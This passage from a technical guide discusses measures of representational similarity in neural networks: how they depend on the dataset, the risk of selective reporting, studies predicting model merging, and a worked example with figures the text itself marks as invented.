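Similarity scores also depend on the images used to compute them. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 datasets, then correlated the scores for all model pairs on one dataset with those on another. The average correlation was 0.76, so much of the pattern carried over, but scores on some datasets, such as medical images and photographs of aircraft, correlated poorly with those on most others. Similarities between self-supervised models were the most consistent across datasets.

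The link between similarity and behaviour also varied across datasets. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, pairs of models with low CKA tended to differ more in accuracy. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. The three measures used (linear CKA, a more local version of CKA, and RSA) gave highly correlated results, so replacing one with another would not have revealed the dependence on the dataset. Adding a second set of inputs may therefore be more useful than adding a fourth measure.

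### More measures, more ways to choose a result

Every additional measure gives a researcher another chance to find the desired result. Suppose someone computes three measures at four layers on two sets of inputs, for a total of 24 analyses. If the analyses were independent and nothing had changed, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% significance test would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The real chance is lower because the analyses are correlated, but it is still well above 5%.

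Some of these choices are easy to overlook. In the vowel study, each trained model had many layers, while the spectral features had only one version. Reporting each model's best layer accounted for 46% of its apparent advantage over the spectral features. Changing the distance used in RSA reversed the result in four of five tests of whether RSA and CKA respond differently to the number of vowels. Khaous and Wisniewski also cite brain imaging, where 70 teams analysed the same dataset with 70 different workflows and reported different results.

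Using one measure does not prevent selective reporting, since a researcher can try several and report only one. It is better to name the main measure, layer and inputs before seeing the results, and then report every measure computed. If the claim is that at least one measure shows a change, the test has to account for trying several measures. The shuffling procedure described for layers also works here. The researcher puts the measures on a common scale and takes the highest score across all of them in every shuffle.

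### When one measure is enough

A single score can be enough to rank candidates for one purpose if someone has tested it for that purpose. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) examines how to choose a vision model and a language model that will work well together. Joining two models takes training, so a forecast that takes little compute is useful.

One study measured neighbourhood overlap for 72 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images before training a layer to connect each pair. It then tested how often the joined system ranked the correct caption first. Overlap correlated with this success rate at 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.83 on another, compared with 0.63 and 0.68 for CKA. The study also examined 392 merges, in which the weights of two fine-tuned copies of a model are averaged. Overlap correlated at 0.67 with the accuracy retained after merging, and CKA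 at 0.25.

Multiplying the overlap by a second score, based on the average overlap between types of model, raised the correlations to 0.90 and 0.91 for joining and 0.70 for merging. Combining two scores therefore helped, but both use the same measure. The direction of the second score also depends on the task, because it favours vision models that overlap more with language models when joining, and models that overlap less with other types when merging. Someone with a third task would have to find out which direction applies.

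A measure that works for one purpose may fail for another. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compares regression and RSA on simulated responses whose correct model is known. Both were nearly perfect in one reference condition. Whitening the features made RSA less accurate under all three ways of generating responses but did not affect regression.

### Predicting behaviour from several measures at once

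The strongest support for using several measures would be a study showing that together they predict the behaviour of new models better than the best single measure does. No published study appears to have shown this for Procrustes or CKA combined with activation sparsity.

The closest study is *Demystifying Mergeability*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned an image model separately on 20 tasks and merged each of the 190 possible pairs of models in five ways. They then predicted the merged model's accuracy from a weighted sum of 28 measures, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. To test the predictions, they held out every pair that involved a given task.

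The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on held-out pairs ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the model size and merging method. It was always higher on the pairs used for fitting. For one model size, it averaged 0.66 on the fitting pairs and 0.54 on the held-out pairs; for the other, the averages were 0.76 and 0.65. Zhou and colleagues removed one group of measures at a time to see which mattered.

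| Group removed | Change in correlation, first model | Change, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | −0.149 | −0.131 |
| Overlap of weight directions | −0.045 | −0.014 |
| Activations | +0.002 | −0.059 |
| Distance between weight changes | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Effective rank of weight changes | +0.020 | +0.012 |

Removing the measures of effective rank improved the predictions, so extra measures can add noise. The four activation measures mattered for only one of the two models, but they were crude. They compared average activations over ten images per task, and averages don't show how a layer arranges its inputs relative to one another. The study therefore isn't evidence for or against combining CKA, Procrustes and sparsity. It also predicts the accuracy of a merged model, not how similarly the two original models behave.

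With so few pairs, a flexible predictor can easily overfit. A small neural network given the same 28 measures did worse than the weighted sum, with an average correlation of 0.49 against 0.54. Gröger and colleagues similarly found that predictors trained on completed joins or merges could do well but became less accurate on model families that were not in their training data.

### A worked report: one model before and after fine-tuning

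The following example shows how several measures can work together without a combined score. **All its figures are invented.**

A team has an image classifier that recognises 20 animal species in daytime photographs. They fine-tune it on photographs taken at night. Before looking at any results, they write down their question, which is whether the fine-tuning changes how the last hidden layer represents daytime photographs, beyond what the same amount of extra daytime training would do. They choose the Procrustes overlap as the main measure.

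The inputs are 1,000 daytime and 1,000 night-time photographs that no model has trained on, with 50 of each species in each set. The layer has 512 ReLU units, and each photograph has its own row.

Shuffling the photographs gives a threshold of 0.31 for the daytime Procrustes overlap. Any sensible result will exceed it, since a model is expected to resemble its own fine-tuned version. A more useful baseline is a set of 19 control models, which the team makes by training the original further on daytime photographs with different random seeds. If night-time training had no special effect, the night-trained model would have a 1 in 20 chance of the lowest overlap among the 20 models, compared with 1 in 6 if there were only five controls.

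| Invented results | Day: fine-tuned | Day: controls | Night: fine-tuned | Night: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA with the original | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.81 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Procrustes overlap with the original | 0.89 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Overlap without any rotation | 0.86 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.63 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, ten neighbours | 0.61 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.38 | 0.58–0.64 |
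| Gini index (original: 0.62 day, 0.60 night) | 0.69 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.68 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Accuracy (original: 91% day, 62% night) | 90% | 90–92% | 84% | 60–63% |
| Predictions that differ from the original's | 6% | 5–7% | 33% | 9–12% |
| Accuracy on blurred copies (original: 78% day) | 67% | 76–79% | – | – |

*Procrustes and CKA.* On daytime photographs, the main measure, Procrustes overlap, shows a change. It is 0.89, lower than in every control. A rotation and rescaling of the original layer therefore reproduces 79% (0.89²) of the new layer's variance, compared with at least 86% in the controls. CKA lies within the control range. This disagreement suggests that the strong directions stayed much the same while weaker ones changed. To check, the team removes the ten strongest components from each layer and compares the rest. The overlap is then 0.66, against 0.84 to 0.89 for the controls.

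Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so each unit keeps its index and the team can also compare the layers without rotating them. Skipping the rotation lowers the overlap by only 0.03 by day, about as much as in the controls, so the daytime change is not mainly a rotation. At night, it lowers the overlap by 0.09.

*Sparsity.* The Gini index rises from 0.62 to 0.69 by day and from 0.60 to 0.68 by night. This could mean that units have become more selective, or that more units never respond. If a share s of the units is silent on every input, the index for the whole layer is

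$$\mathrm{Gini}=s+(1-s)\,\mathrm{Gini}_{\text{active}}$$

The original model has 16 silent units and the fine-tuned model has 112. The score calculated for the active units alone is 0.61 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after by day, and 0.59 both before and after by night. The active units are therefore no more selective than before, and the silent units account for the whole rise.

The team plots the original and new daytime activations together using PCA. The two components explain 41% of the variance, and most of the photographs whose original and new points lie farthest apart show foxes. In the full activations, foxes have a neighbourhood overlap of 0.35, compared with 0.57 to 0.65 in the controls. A new set of 50 fox photographs gives 0.37, so the pattern does not depend on the first set of photographs or on the plot.

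In the behavioural tests, accuracy and the share of changed predictions on ordinary daytime photographs are both within the control range. Someone who ran only these tests would conclude that nothing important had changed. But on blurred photographs, accuracy drops by 11 percentage points, and no control shows a similar drop. The team had planned the blur test in advance because the model must work with cheap cameras.

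The team also trains new linear probes on both layers to identify subspecies. It uses these fine labels because Almudévar and Ortega show that functional agreement on a detailed task carries over to coarser tasks derived from it. Probe accuracy falls from 74% to 65%, while the controls stay between 72% and 75%. Some linearly readable information has therefore been lost, and the loss is not only in the model's own output layer.

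The team can conclude that night-time training changed the daytime representation more than extra daytime training did, mostly in weaker directions and especially for foxes. They can also report that the model became less accurate on blurred photographs, but they cannot yet say that the change in representation caused this. To test this, they could use the fitted rotation to restore the original weaker directions in the new model and see whether accuracy on blurred photographs recovers. They have only one fine-tuned model, so they would need to repeat the night-time training with other seeds before making a claim about such training in general.

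Other combinations of results would call for different explanations. The table gives the likeliest reading of each and a way to check it.

| Pattern, relative to the controls | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| All measures and behaviour unchanged | No detectable change on these inputs | Rarer or harder inputs |
| CKA unchanged, Procrustes lower | Weaker directions have changed | Compare the layers without their strongest components |
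| CKA much lower, neighbourhood overlap unchanged | A few inputs or one group have moved far away | A PCA plot, and CKA without the extreme inputs |
| CKA and Procrustes unchanged, neighbourhood overlap lower | Broad categories are intact, but the order within them has changed | Neighbourhood overlap for each class |
| Procrustes unchanged, sparsity different | The same geometry lies on different axes | Overlap without rotation, and the effect of removing units |
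| Pictures differ, all other measures unchanged | The projection may have produced the difference | Other seeds, and the same groups in the full activations |
| Similarity unchanged, behaviour different | The later layers have changed, or a weak direction matters | Swap the output layers, and train new probes |
| Similarity lower, behaviour unchanged | Later layers compensate, as in the networks of Braun and colleagues, or the change concerns information the task does not need | Stitching in both directions, and tests of robustness |
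| Results differ between sets of inputs | The change is specific to some inputs | Report each set separately instead of averaging |
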